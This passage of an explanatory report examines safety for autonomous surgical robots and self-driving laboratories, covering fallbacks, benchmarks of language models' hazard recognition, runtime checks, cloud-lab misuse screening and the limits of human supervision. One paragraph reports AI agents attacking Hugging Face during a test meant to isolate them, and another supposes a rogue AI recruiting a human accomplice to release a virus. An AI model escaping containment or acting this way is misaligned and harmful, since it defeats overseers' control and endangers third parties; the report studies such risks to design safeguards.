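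That would be excessive for a change to a menu, but reasonable for a change to how the robot identifies ducts. The safety case can help because it links each piece of evidence to a specific claim. A new clip applier would require new leak tests, but the evidence about identification might still hold. A retrained policy could affect all five claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), which uses a nuclear inspection robot as its example, reports that people still update safety cases largely by hand, at high cost and with frequent errors. A later section covers the legal rules on updates.

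### Stopping halfway through

A self-driving car that meets a problem it can't handle can often pull over. This isn't always safe, but it usually gives people time to decide what to do. An operation has no equally safe stopping point, because the patient is under anaesthetic with open incisions and someone or something has to finish the procedure.

The danger of stopping depends on when the robot stops. Before the first clip, the robot could withdraw its instruments, and the patient could have the operation another day. After it has clipped and cut both tubes, there may be time to wait for help. But if a clip slips off a cut artery, the patient will bleed until someone stops the bleeding, so freezing is one of the worst things the robot could do.

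*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025), which concerns inspection robots, says that the safety argument for an autonomous machine must specify how it handles failures without human intervention. For surgery, Singh's *Roadmap to Autonomous Surgery* (2022) proposes one component to predict, detect and control emergencies, and another to recognise situations beyond the robot's abilities and call for a human. The second component would not help a fully autonomous system if no human were available. Singh also notes that surgeons sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery, which could be difficult for a fully autonomous system.

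Developers could make it less dangerous for a robot to stop partway through an operation by dividing the operation into short steps that each end with the patient stable. The robot would check its instruments, its view and its identification of the anatomy before starting any step that it couldn't safely interrupt. It could also keep a spare arm ready to press on a bleeding vessel. A remote surgeon could take over after some software failures, but not if the robot's arms or the network connection had failed.

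An autonomous surgical robot would still need a fallback, because even if its hardware were as reliable as the da Vinci's, someone else would have to finish about one operation in 1,100. Until a robot can handle such failures itself, a hospital needs a surgeon close enough to step in, so the robot would be supervised rather than fully autonomous.

### Safer than whom?

"Safe enough" also depends on what would happen to the patient without the robot. One possible standard is that the robot must be as safe as the best surgeon. The argument for it is that a mistake in the software could recur in every hospital that uses it, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Patients who would otherwise have had an excellent surgeon also have good reason to object to an average robot.

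However, nobody can easily identify the best surgeon from injury counts. By the zero-failure formula, a surgeon with 1,000 operations and no duct injuries could still have a true injury rate of almost 0.3%. Few patients get the best surgeon anyway. If a robot were safer than most surgeons but not all of them, keeping it out of every hospital would lead to more injuries.

The average surgeon is a more practical standard, but surgeons' results vary widely. In one study cited by Burns and colleagues, surgeons who had performed more than 80 gallbladder removals had 44% lower odds of causing a duct injury than those who had performed fewer than 20. Yip and Das (2017) argue in *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* that autonomy could reduce the variation between experts and novices and between large cities and remote communities.

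A developer could also choose an average that is easier to beat. An autonomous robot would need only about 415 operations without a failure to meet the average for surgeon-controlled robots, compared with 1,300 for ordinary keyhole surgery. Ordinary keyhole surgery is the right comparison if the robot's patients would otherwise have had it. The patients must match too. If the robot is not used on people with inflamed gallbladders or unusual anatomy, its developers should compare it with surgeons' results in low-risk patients. The target in the safety case above would then be closer to 0.15% than 0.23%.

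The lowest standard is that the robot be better than no treatment. Singh reports that low-income countries have 12% of the world's population but only 2% of its surgeons. Even in the United States, most patients eligible for clot removal after a stroke don't receive it. For someone who cannot reach a specialist in time, a robot with twice a specialist's complication rate could still be much better than no treatment. This depends on the disease, since an untreated stroke can cause lasting disability within hours, while many people with gallstones can wait for a surgeon.

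The fairest comparison for an autonomous system is the care that a particular patient would otherwise realistically receive, including transfer to another hospital or an operation by a remote surgeon. This allows a lower standard where there is no alternative, but a hospital could exploit it by dismissing its surgeons and then justifying a mediocre robot on the grounds that no surgeon is available. Approval on this basis should therefore apply only to named places and conditions, and should end when better care becomes available.

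The same places also have the worst backup when a robot cannot finish an operation, so results from hospitals with surgeons on call would overstate the robot's safety there. A trial for those places would have to count every operation that the robot could not finish alone as a failure.

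## What dangers are particular to a laboratory that runs itself?

Unlike a surgical robot, which leaves a patient with open incisions if it stops halfway through an operation, a self-driving laboratory can usually stop and wait until someone arrives in the morning. But it may hold dangerous chemicals or living organisms, accept orders from people its staff have never met, and produce results faster than anyone can check them. These conditions can lead to accidents, misuse and false findings, and each needs different safeguards.

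### Accidents with nobody in the room

In chemistry and materials science, the main risks are toxic fumes, fires and explosions. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* notes that these laboratories typically handle small quantities, which limits the scale of most such accidents. Small quantities offer less protection in biology, because an escaped organism can multiply.

An unattended laboratory keeps people away from accidents, but nobody is there to notice the early signs of one. The University of Delaware's *Incident Involving Unattended Reaction* describes a fire in a laboratory without robots. The researcher had reportedly run the same reaction before in the same apparatus, but it needed a high-pressure reactor to be safe. Solvent stored nearby fed the fire, and the sprinklers ran for about two and a half hours. The university concluded that the head of the research group must approve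 every unattended reaction in advance. That rule would be hard to apply in a self-driving laboratory, where software may choose a reaction at night that nobody has seen, so people would have to approve a range of reactions instead.

Robots can also miss hazards that a person would see. According to *PREVENT* (2025), the laser scanner on a mobile robot may not detect a vial, a contaminated glove or a spill in its path, and a robot arm may drop a vial without detecting it. The software then continues with incorrect information about the room. *LabRobFail* (2026), a collection of robot failures in chemistry laboratories, includes a less obvious case in which a robot inserts a glass rod at the wrong angle and fails to stir the mixture properly.

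A laboratory that runs itself can repeat a small error until it becomes a large one. *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs* (Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues, 2024) describes a script that weighs powder into vials. If the programmer leaves out the line that tells the robot arm to collect the finished vial, the next vial collides with it. A person at the bench would stop the script after one breakage, but with nobody there and no automatic check, it could keep going.

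### A thin record of incidents

Wattoo and colleagues report only minor real incidents. At the Hein Lab, a self-driving chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia, the glass door of a powder dispenser broke because a programmer forgot to include the command to open it.

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, lists more serious events, including reactions that overheated under conditions an AI had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups that brought incompatible chemicals together, and errors that compromised the containment of biological experiments. It gives no dates, places or numbers, so the list shows what people in the field worry about more than how often such events happen.

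Nobody can calculate an accident rate from this, because that requires counts of both incidents and the hours or operations that laboratories have run. Ordinary laboratories also keep such records poorly. *A new approach for explosion accident prevention in chemical research laboratories* examines a university explosion that followed several unrecorded near misses. People had noticed sparks from ungrounded metal equipment the day before, but nobody investigated.

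Self-driving laboratories could do better, since their software can log every command. *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* asks researchers to publish each step's error rate, how the system failed and whether it recovered. It also calls for a formal safety case before a laboratory runs unattended. *Safe-SDL* proposes an international system for reporting incidents, like those in aviation and nuclear power.

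### Can language models recognise a hazard?

If a language model plans the experiments, its knowledge of safety matters. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on multiple-choice questions and on 404 realistic laboratory scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o, answered up to 87% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. But when the models had to list the hazards in a scenario themselves, none scored above 70%. They were weakest at identifying improper operation, averaging 53%.

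GPT-4o-mini, a small model, scored highest at listing hazards, but it wrote longer lists and so had more chances to be right. When Zhou and colleagues limited every model to the same number of hazards, the larger GPT-4o did better.

Those models are now old. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones in March 2026 with images from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. For each of 164 tasks, a model had to identify what was unsafe, explain the danger and plan a response, which could be to stop or refuse. The table compares two of the strongest models with people trained in the field.

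| Measure (%) | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions answered correctly | 76.4 | 77.1 | 92.0 |
| Overall safety score | 53.7 | 52.6 | 87.3 |
| Unsafe factors found | 70.4 | 67.5 | 84.8 |
| Listed factors that were correct | 41.8 | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| High-risk situations judged correctly | 67.1 | 77.1 | 94.5 |

The overall score overstates how dangerous the models are, because it penalises false alarms as well as missed hazards. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors, not far below the human figure, but more than half of the factors it listed were wrong. A laboratory could tolerate some false alarms. More worryingly, GPT-5.2 underestimated the danger in about a third of high-risk situations, compared with 5.5% for humans.

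Some mistakes occurred because the models focused mostly on opaque, high-contrast objects and tended to overlook transparent glass containers. When Sun and colleagues removed the explicit safety rules from the prompt, the two models they examined became much less safe.

These scores are for models from early 2026 and before, and newer ones may do better. Even a large improvement might not be enough for unattended work, because a model that misjudged one hazardous step in a hundred would misjudge about ten in a run with a thousand such steps.

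### Boundaries and runtime checks

*Safe-SDL* assumes that the model planning the experiments will sometimes be wrong, and puts separate safety software between the model and the equipment. People first define the conditions in which the laboratory may operate. The framework represents the state of the laboratory as a list of numbers, x, which includes temperatures, pressures and the positions of robots. Each limit is then a function that must not rise above zero:

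c(x) ≤ 0

For a reactor that must stay below 100 °C, c(x) would be the temperature minus 100. Other limits might keep incompatible chemicals apart or restrict which organisms the laboratory may handle.

A second safeguard acts while an experiment is running. It corrects unsafe commands in the same way as the filter that keeps a surgical instrument out of a forbidden zone, but the boundary can be a temperature:

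rate of temperature rise ≤ γ × (maximum temperature − current temperature)

Suppose the maximum is 100 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the reactor may warm by up to 4 °C a minute, and at 95 °C by only 0.5 °C.

This works only while the cooling system can keep up. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it, no command will help. *Safe-SDL* therefore also requires a check before each operation:

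1. The model submits a request, and the software logs it.
2. The software reserves the equipment and records its current state.
3. A simulation runs the whole operation.
4. The software compares the simulated result with the limits.
5. The equipment carries out the operation while sensors monitor it.
6. The software confirms that the result matches the request.

A failure at the checking, execution or confirmation stage cancels the operation, and the system must not retry until someone has acknowledged the failure and found its cause. In *Safe-SDL*'s main example, a model proposes adding a catalyst all at once. The simulation predicts a spike to 300 °C, the software rejects the request, and the model then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but provides no measurements from it.

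The framework as a whole is untested. *Safe-SDL* contains no new experiments and relies on published results, including those of Zhou and colleagues. These results are a good reason not to trust a language model alone, but they don't show that the proposed checks would catch its mistakes.

Wattoo and colleagues tested a simpler runtime check, RABIT. It has 11 general rules, such as a ban on moving a robot arm into a device whose door is closed, and four rules specific to the Hein Lab. It checks each command against these rules before the equipment acts, and afterward checks that the equipment is in the expected state. The researchers deliberately broke every rule, either in a simulator or on a testbed with cheap robot arms and mock-up devices, and RABIT detected every violation.

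The researchers then asked a colleague to introduce bugs as an inexperienced programmer might. RABIT caught every error involving the dispenser's door but missed a collision between two robot arms. Each arm had its own coordinate system, and converting between the two gave an average error of 3 cm, so RABIT could not determine the arms' relative positions. They solved this by letting only one arm move at a time or by putting a virtual wall between the arms.

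RABIT stops the experiment when it detects a problem, which is usually the right response. But Wattoo and colleagues warn that stopping could leave a robot arm holding a volatile substance, and someone might then bump into the arm. Like a surgical robot, a laboratory needs a planned way to stop.

*Safe-SDL* would let a laboratory move from constant human monitoring to more independent work after, typically, hundreds of operations without an incident. That is too few, because by the zero-failure formula used earlier for surgery, 300 operations without an incident rule out only incident rates above about 1%. The AutoDNA run reported in *Nature* took 11,382 instrument operations, so a 1% rate would mean more than 100 incidents in a single experiment.

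Some protection should not depend on software. A pressure relief valve opens even if every computer has failed, and a laboratory that stores only a little solvent cannot have a large solvent fire. Such measures matter most for very fast processes. One technique for making materials heats them above 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, too fast for a person watching to react.

### Ordering something harmful

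A cloud laboratory is an automated laboratory that customers use remotely. Companies have long paid contractors to do experiments for them, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) points out that a cloud laboratory's customers can still specify the experiment themselves. Cloud laboratories give honest researchers access to equipment they could not afford, but they could also provide a malicious customer with equipment and precision that the customer lacks.

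One safeguard is to check who customers are and whether they have a legitimate reason for their order. Another is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which biologists buy from specialist companies. The company compares the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and investigates any worrying match before deciding whether to fill the order. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* dates the industry's common approach to 2009, when leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and follow guidelines for alerting the authorities.

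The consortium's rules bind only its members. In the United States, a 2024 federal framework tied research funding to the use of suppliers that screen their orders, but a May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace it. A funding condition also does not apply to buyers who spend private money. The Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, recommends screening all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the units that make up DNA), including private-sector orders. It also recommends requiring suppliers to verify their customers and report anyone who fails the checks.

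*Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes federal safety guidelines for biomedical laboratories and identifies ten key components of good practice. But a laboratory could handle every sample safely and still carry out a harmful order.

SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that cloud laboratories also complicate export controls, which governments use to keep sensitive goods and knowledge from reaching the wrong people abroad. A foreign customer might send only instructions and receive only data, while the equipment never crosses a border.

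A common objection to automation is that it removes people who might refuse to take part. A technician who carries out an experiment by hand has to read the procedure and may ask what it is for. In a cloud laboratory, the staff who restock the machines may never see the procedure. Le Cong, a Stanford researcher who co-founded a company that makes AI for laboratories, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a rogue AI would still need a human accomplice to get a virus manufactured and released. This is less reassuring if the accomplice doesn't have to know what they are helping with. Someone who loads reagents for an unknown customer might have no reason to refuse.

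Automation does remove technicians who might stop a dangerous order, but they may provide less protection than the objection suggests. Many would not recognise a dangerous procedure, especially if they saw only part of it. Software can screen every order and keep a complete record, but any gap in its rules will apply to every order. A cloud laboratory could have software screen all orders and a trained biologist review the unusual ones. The biologist would need the power to refuse an order even if the company loses a customer.

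### What the trial of novices leaves open

In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial testing whether language models help beginners do biology in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants attempted tasks that together resembled the steps of producing a virus. One group could use mid-2025 language models and the other had only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core sequence, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

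The result suggests that advice from those models was not enough to make up for a lack of practical skill. It is weaker evidence that AI gives no help at all, because so few people in either group finished. Newer models may also give better advice.

The trial is weak evidence about robotic laboratories because its participants did the work by hand. A robot that pipettes accurately could remove the obstacle that stopped most of them. But a customer of a cloud laboratory would need a procedure that the machines could run, and would have to get past the screening. Researchers could test this by having novices attempt harmless experiments through a cloud laboratory, with and without AI, and counting how many succeeded and how many suspicious-looking orders the staff questioned.

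### False findings faster than anyone can check them

A laboratory that is safe for its staff can still do damage by adding many errors to the scientific literature. The dispute over A-Lab's 41 claimed materials showed that a few weeks of automated results can create a lot of work for specialists.

A robotic laboratory's speed can leave people with more false findings to check. Suppose that a laboratory tests 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 10 work. Its test detects 80% of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 5% of those that don't. The laboratory will report 8 real discoveries and about 50 false ones, so about 86% of its findings will be wrong. A human team using the same test would have the same proportion of false findings. But a robotic laboratory that worked ten times as fast would produce ten times as many false findings in the same time, with no more people able to check them.

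Repeating the test on everything that passed would leave about six real discoveries and two or three false ones, but only if the errors are random. A-Lab's algorithm would have made the same errors again.

*Safe-SDL* describes an example from automated chemistry in which a reaction produced both the intended molecule and an unwanted one with exactly the same mass. The instrument identified molecules by mass, so it could not tell them apart. The system treated the synthesis as a success and continued, producing a complex mixture. The remedy was to add a second instrument that works on a different principle. The same error could cause an accident if the next step were dangerous with the wrong molecule.

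A robot can reproduce a faulty measurement exactly, which makes a false result look more trustworthy. This limits Cong's argument that automation should make science more reliable because machines can reproduce details such as temperature exactly. He cites a survey of about 1,500 scientists in which roughly 70% had failed to replicate other people's experiments. He is probably right about errors that come from careless or poorly described work.

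*Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop* (Ferreira da Silva, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports that an X-ray facility in California can now collect data in 30 seconds that used to take an hour, while its operators need minutes to adjust an experiment. The workshop's panel considered automation unavoidable there, but warned that introducing it hastily could cause systematic errors.

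A laboratory could respond by publishing only what it can check. It could reserve part of its robots' time for repeating experiments, include samples with known answers in every batch, and send its most important results to a laboratory with different equipment. These checks would slow the laboratory down, so one judged by its number of discoveries would have a reason to skip them.

### Is it enough to limit what the machine may do?

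A model's capability is what it could devise, such as a procedure for making a toxic compound. Its authority is what the laboratory's equipment and controls allow it to do. Even a brilliant model can only produce text if it has no access to a laboratory, whereas a mediocre one could start a fire if it controls a room full of reactive chemicals.

Authority is easier to limit, because people can do it without understanding how the model works. They can lock away dangerous materials, cap a heater's temperature or restrict the model to a list of approved operations. Cong recommends telling an AI system that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval." However, the model may not follow an instruction in a prompt. The limit is much stronger if separate software blocks unapproved actions.

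*LabGuard* (2026) shows how written rules can become limits of this kind. For example, it converts a ban on mixing a substance with sodium hypochlorite (bleach) into a check that runs during the experiment. But the check depends on correct labels, so if someone has mislabelled the bleach bottle, the software will allow the mixture.

Limits on single actions can also miss dangers that arise from a combination of steps, since a procedure can make a dangerous product even when each step is harmless and permitted. The safety software therefore has to assess the whole procedure, which requires some of the same chemical knowledge as planning it. Where that knowledge is lacking, the laboratory has to use narrower limits, which rule out some of the new chemistry it is meant to explore.

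The limits may also fail if they are only software. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August. The attack involved no laboratory equipment, but a laboratory's safeguards could fail in the same way if they relied on similar isolation. Physical limits, such as a locked cabinet or a heater that cannot reach an unsafe temperature, do not depend on software.

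Limiting the system's authority works best against accidents, because physical limits can cap the damage whatever the model outputs. It works less well against misuse, because a customer could take a harmful design to a laboratory with weaker controls. It does almost nothing to prevent false findings, since a laboratory can reach a wrong conclusion using only approved materials and steps. Someone must also be able to widen the limits for legitimate experiments, so the protection depends partly on how carefully that person reviews each request.

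## Does a human supervisor make an autonomous machine safer?

Most of the robots described so far worked with a person nearby who could step in, and many proposals for using such machines in hospitals would keep that person. Yip and Das suggested in 2017 that supervised autonomy may be the most promising level for surgery because it combines a machine's precise movements with a surgeon's oversight. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present even if the robot did the operating.

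All this assumes that a supervisor will notice a mistake and be able to correct it. Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery* that researchers have put much more effort into making surgical robots autonomous than into studying how surgeons can oversee them.

### The ironies of automation

The classic doubts about supervision come from *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote mainly about the control rooms of industrial plants, where operators who had once run the process by hand now watched a computer run it. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hard cases, with less practice than before because the machine does the routine work.

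Manual skill fades when people don't use it. An experienced operator moves an industrial plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

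Supervisors also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for its state. Someone who has to take over suddenly from a computer has no time to prepare this way.

Watching a machine is hard in itself. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. And if the computer is there because it decides faster and better than a person, checking its decisions as it makes them is, in Bainbridge's words, "an impossible task" for that person.

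A surgeon watching a robot cut tissue has more to look at than someone monitoring a control room, so the half-hour limit may not apply directly. But lost practice is at least as serious a problem in surgery, since operating depends on manual skill.

### A simple model

Supervision can prevent harm, but it can also cause harm if the supervisor interrupts a machine that was working properly. A formula can weigh the two effects:

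harm = e(1 − d × s) + h

Here e is the rate at which the machine makes errors that would injure someone if nobody corrected them, d is the chance that the supervisor notices such an error in time, and s is the chance that the rescue then works. The last term, h, is the harm from needless takeovers. Without a supervisor, the harm is e.

The table uses invented numbers, with h at 0.1% throughout.

| Case | e | d | s | Harm without supervisor | Harm with supervisor |
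|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone machine | 1% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1% | 0.62% |
| Error-prone machine, supervisor out of practice | 1% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1% | 0.86% |
| Reliable machine | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.152% |
| Reliable machine, supervisor inattentive | 0.1% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1% | 0.184% |

The same supervisor prevents more than a third of the harm from the first machine but makes the reliable one about 50% more dangerous. The two effects balance when e = h / (d × s), which is about 0.21% when d is 0.6 and s is 0.8.

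The case against supervision depends entirely on h. If needless takeovers never hurt anyone, a supervisor could be useless but not harmful. The model wrongly treats the terms as independent. An inattentive supervisor would probably take over less often, so h would fall along with d, which makes the last row too pessimistic.

Nobody seems to have measured all four terms for any one surgical robot. For SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, the best evidence on e is eight successes, which are consistent with a failure rate as high as 31%. Experiments have measured parts of d. The evidence on s comes mostly from driving, and there is hardly any evidence on h.

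### Noticing the mistake

Before a robot can cut bone along a planned path, its software has to line up a scan of the patient with the patient's position on the table. If the alignment is off, the robot will cut in the wrong place. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, people looked at displays of such alignments for spine surgery and judged how far off they were. They did better than chance, but not well enough to be a reliable check. A similar experiment on the pelvis gave similar results. Software can't easily replace human checkers, since one automated check failed in more than 6% of cases even in the application it was built for.

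These participants knew their job was to look for errors. People who expect a machine to be right may look less carefully. This is part of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite two experiments in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In one, doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping them look for growths in the bowel. In the other, doctors were significantly worse at detecting breast cancer on X-rays when they expected AI support.

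There can also be social pressure to agree with the machine. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that an expert who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Agreeing may feel safer. (A later section asks whether it is fair to blame a supervisor who went along with the machine.)

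Having less to do may also make people less attentive. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that staff at the operating table can disengage when the surgeon controls more of the instruments from the console. Developers of robotic assistants usually count a lighter workload as a success. *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that help a surgeon by, for example, steering the camera or holding tissue. The results it lists mostly concern workload, speed and ease of use, and rarely whether the surgeon caught the robot's mistakes. None of the experiments were done on living patients; 62% used artificial models, and the rest were simulations or ex vivo.

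### Taking over in time

A supervisor who notices an error still has to work out what is happening and act. Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues report in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (2025) that drivers of partly automated cars take between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when there is no emergency. An emergency may speed people up, but the extra mental load can also delay them.

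Their own experiment used the surgeon's console of a da Vinci robot as a driving simulator. Fifteen licensed drivers typed a text message with their heads outside the console while the simulated car drove itself for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. In half the scenarios the pedestrian was safely on the pavement, so the right response was not to brake. Because the task was driving, the results don't give a value of s for surgery. But the same design, with a bleeding vessel instead of a pedestrian, would measure d, s and the rate of needless takeovers together.

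Surgical scissors can close on the wrong duct in less than a second, too fast for a supervisor who reacts to the movement itself to stop them. Bainbridge thought that industrial processes that fail within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that if nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

A laboratory often allows much more time. If a robot has put the wrong vial in a heater that is still cold, a scientist can stop the run and think for an hour. Stopping usually ruins only the experiment, so h is small too. If h were 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the break-even error rate in the model would fall from 0.21% to 0.02%, and supervision would be worthwhile even for a very reliable machine. The exceptions are reactions that run away faster than anyone can respond.

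### Stepping in when nothing is wrong

AutoLabs is the clearest example of people making an autonomous system worse. Its laboratory procedures were sometimes less accurate when non-experts answered its questions. These users helped plan the procedures rather than watching a robot, so the result is only weak evidence about human supervision.

Bainbridge cites an older study in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work.

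A supervisor's experience affects when they intervene. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices, intermediate users and experts supervised a mobile robot in four scenarios, each with a predefined point at which the robot failed. Novices' timing differed significantly from both other groups'. They relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stalling near a wall, while people who knew the robot's behaviour gave it longer to recover by itself. In surgery, waiting longer would reduce needless takeovers but leave less time for a rescue when the robot did not recover.

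Alarms have the same trade-off. The failure alarm described in the section on safety testing went off in 2.5% of successful runs. If a surgeon took over at each of these false alarms, and one takeover in 25 injured the patient, h would be 0.1%, the value assumed in the model. Nobody knows whether one in 25 is realistic. An interruption may tear tissue if it comes in the middle of a stitch, but may be harmless while the robot is moving between tasks.

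### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most prominent medical test of Bainbridge's claim about lost practice has been in colonoscopy. A doctor (the endoscopist) passes a camera through the bowel and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still does the whole procedure.

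Four Polish centres introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, it switched on or off automatically according to the date of the examination. Budzyń and colleagues used the centres' records to compare examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

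Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex and appeared in all four centres. However, the average number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its national bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, weeks after the centres began using AI. The number of examinations in the study, including those done with AI, then rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggests that a heavier workload may have tired or hurried the doctors. This is possible, but these figures include only diagnostic examinations. The centres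 had room for more of them because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

A more serious problem is that the extra patients came from waiting lists and may have differed in ways that age and sex don't capture. Margaret Zhou (2025) raises this objection in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* and adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

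The examinations done with AI in the second period also suggest that the patients may have been different. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the rate without AI before the system arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If AI helps that much, 25.3% is surprisingly low, perhaps because the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups had already come to rely on it. Zhou considers this hard to support without examining each trial's design.

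Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have changed their habits, for example by searching less actively. A changed habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either would be equally bad for a patient examined on a day without AI.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison that was planned in advance. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

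| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced group's improvement with AI was statistically significant. For the experienced group, the odds of finding a growth after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The adjusted odds ratio in the Polish study was 0.69. The Norwegian results are therefore evidence against a lasting loss that large, though the two studies measured detection differently.

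The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them had up to two more years of experience by then, which could have hidden a loss.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. A Japanese study doesn't fit this explanation well. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed one centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had AI. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. But the doctors may have improved for other reasons over three years, which could have hidden a loss here too.

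A 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, fairly calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish study does not establish that AI makes doctors worse, but it is a reason to run a better trial.

None of these studies tests the situation that matters most for autonomous surgery, in which a surgeon only watches a robot operate. The endoscopists still steered the camera and removed growths by hand in every examination. A surgeon who only watched would get no manual practice from the robot's operations, so the loss of skill could be much greater. Bainbridge worried that the first supervisors of automated plants were relying on skills from their years of manual work, which their successors would never acquire. A later section discusses how whole professions could become dependent in this way.

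### Failures that no test foresaw

The strongest reason to keep a supervisor is that the robot's error rate in the model, e, comes from tests, which cover only what somebody thought to include. Suppose trials put the error rate at 0.1%, but the true rate is 0.3% because some patients have anatomy that nobody tested. Based on the trial figures, a supervisor would do more harm than good, but at the true error rate, supervision would reduce the rate of harm from 0.3% to 0.256%.

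*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that variation in how people work is indispensable, although engineers tend to treat it as a weakness to control with procedures and automation. According to the article, few procedures or automated systems would work without people who adapt to circumstances. In the rabbit operations, for example, a surgeon took over from the phase-recognition software after it failed with a new endoscope.

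A supervisor's intervention can also protect later patients. If a surgeon in one hospital stops a robot from making a bad cut, the manufacturer can look for the same fault in every copy.

This argument is convincing for new machines. Under the zero-failure formula from the section on testing, a robot would need about 1,400 operations without a failure to show that its error rate was below the model's break-even point of 0.21%. No autonomous surgical robot has come close to that number, so removing the surgeon now would be reckless. The argument weakens as successful operations accumulate. It also assumes that supervisors can recognise and handle situations they have never seen, where a lack of practice matters most.

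### Better supervision

Some of these problems arise because the supervisor's job is badly designed. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes that a supervisor who decides when to intervene has to watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. It proposes instead a robot that estimates its own uncertainty and asks for help. Cho and colleagues describe displays that show where in the surgical field the robot's alignment can be trusted. Such signals should raise d, but they don't help when the software is confident and wrong. A robot that had mistaken the main bile duct for the cystic duct might show no uncertainty at all.

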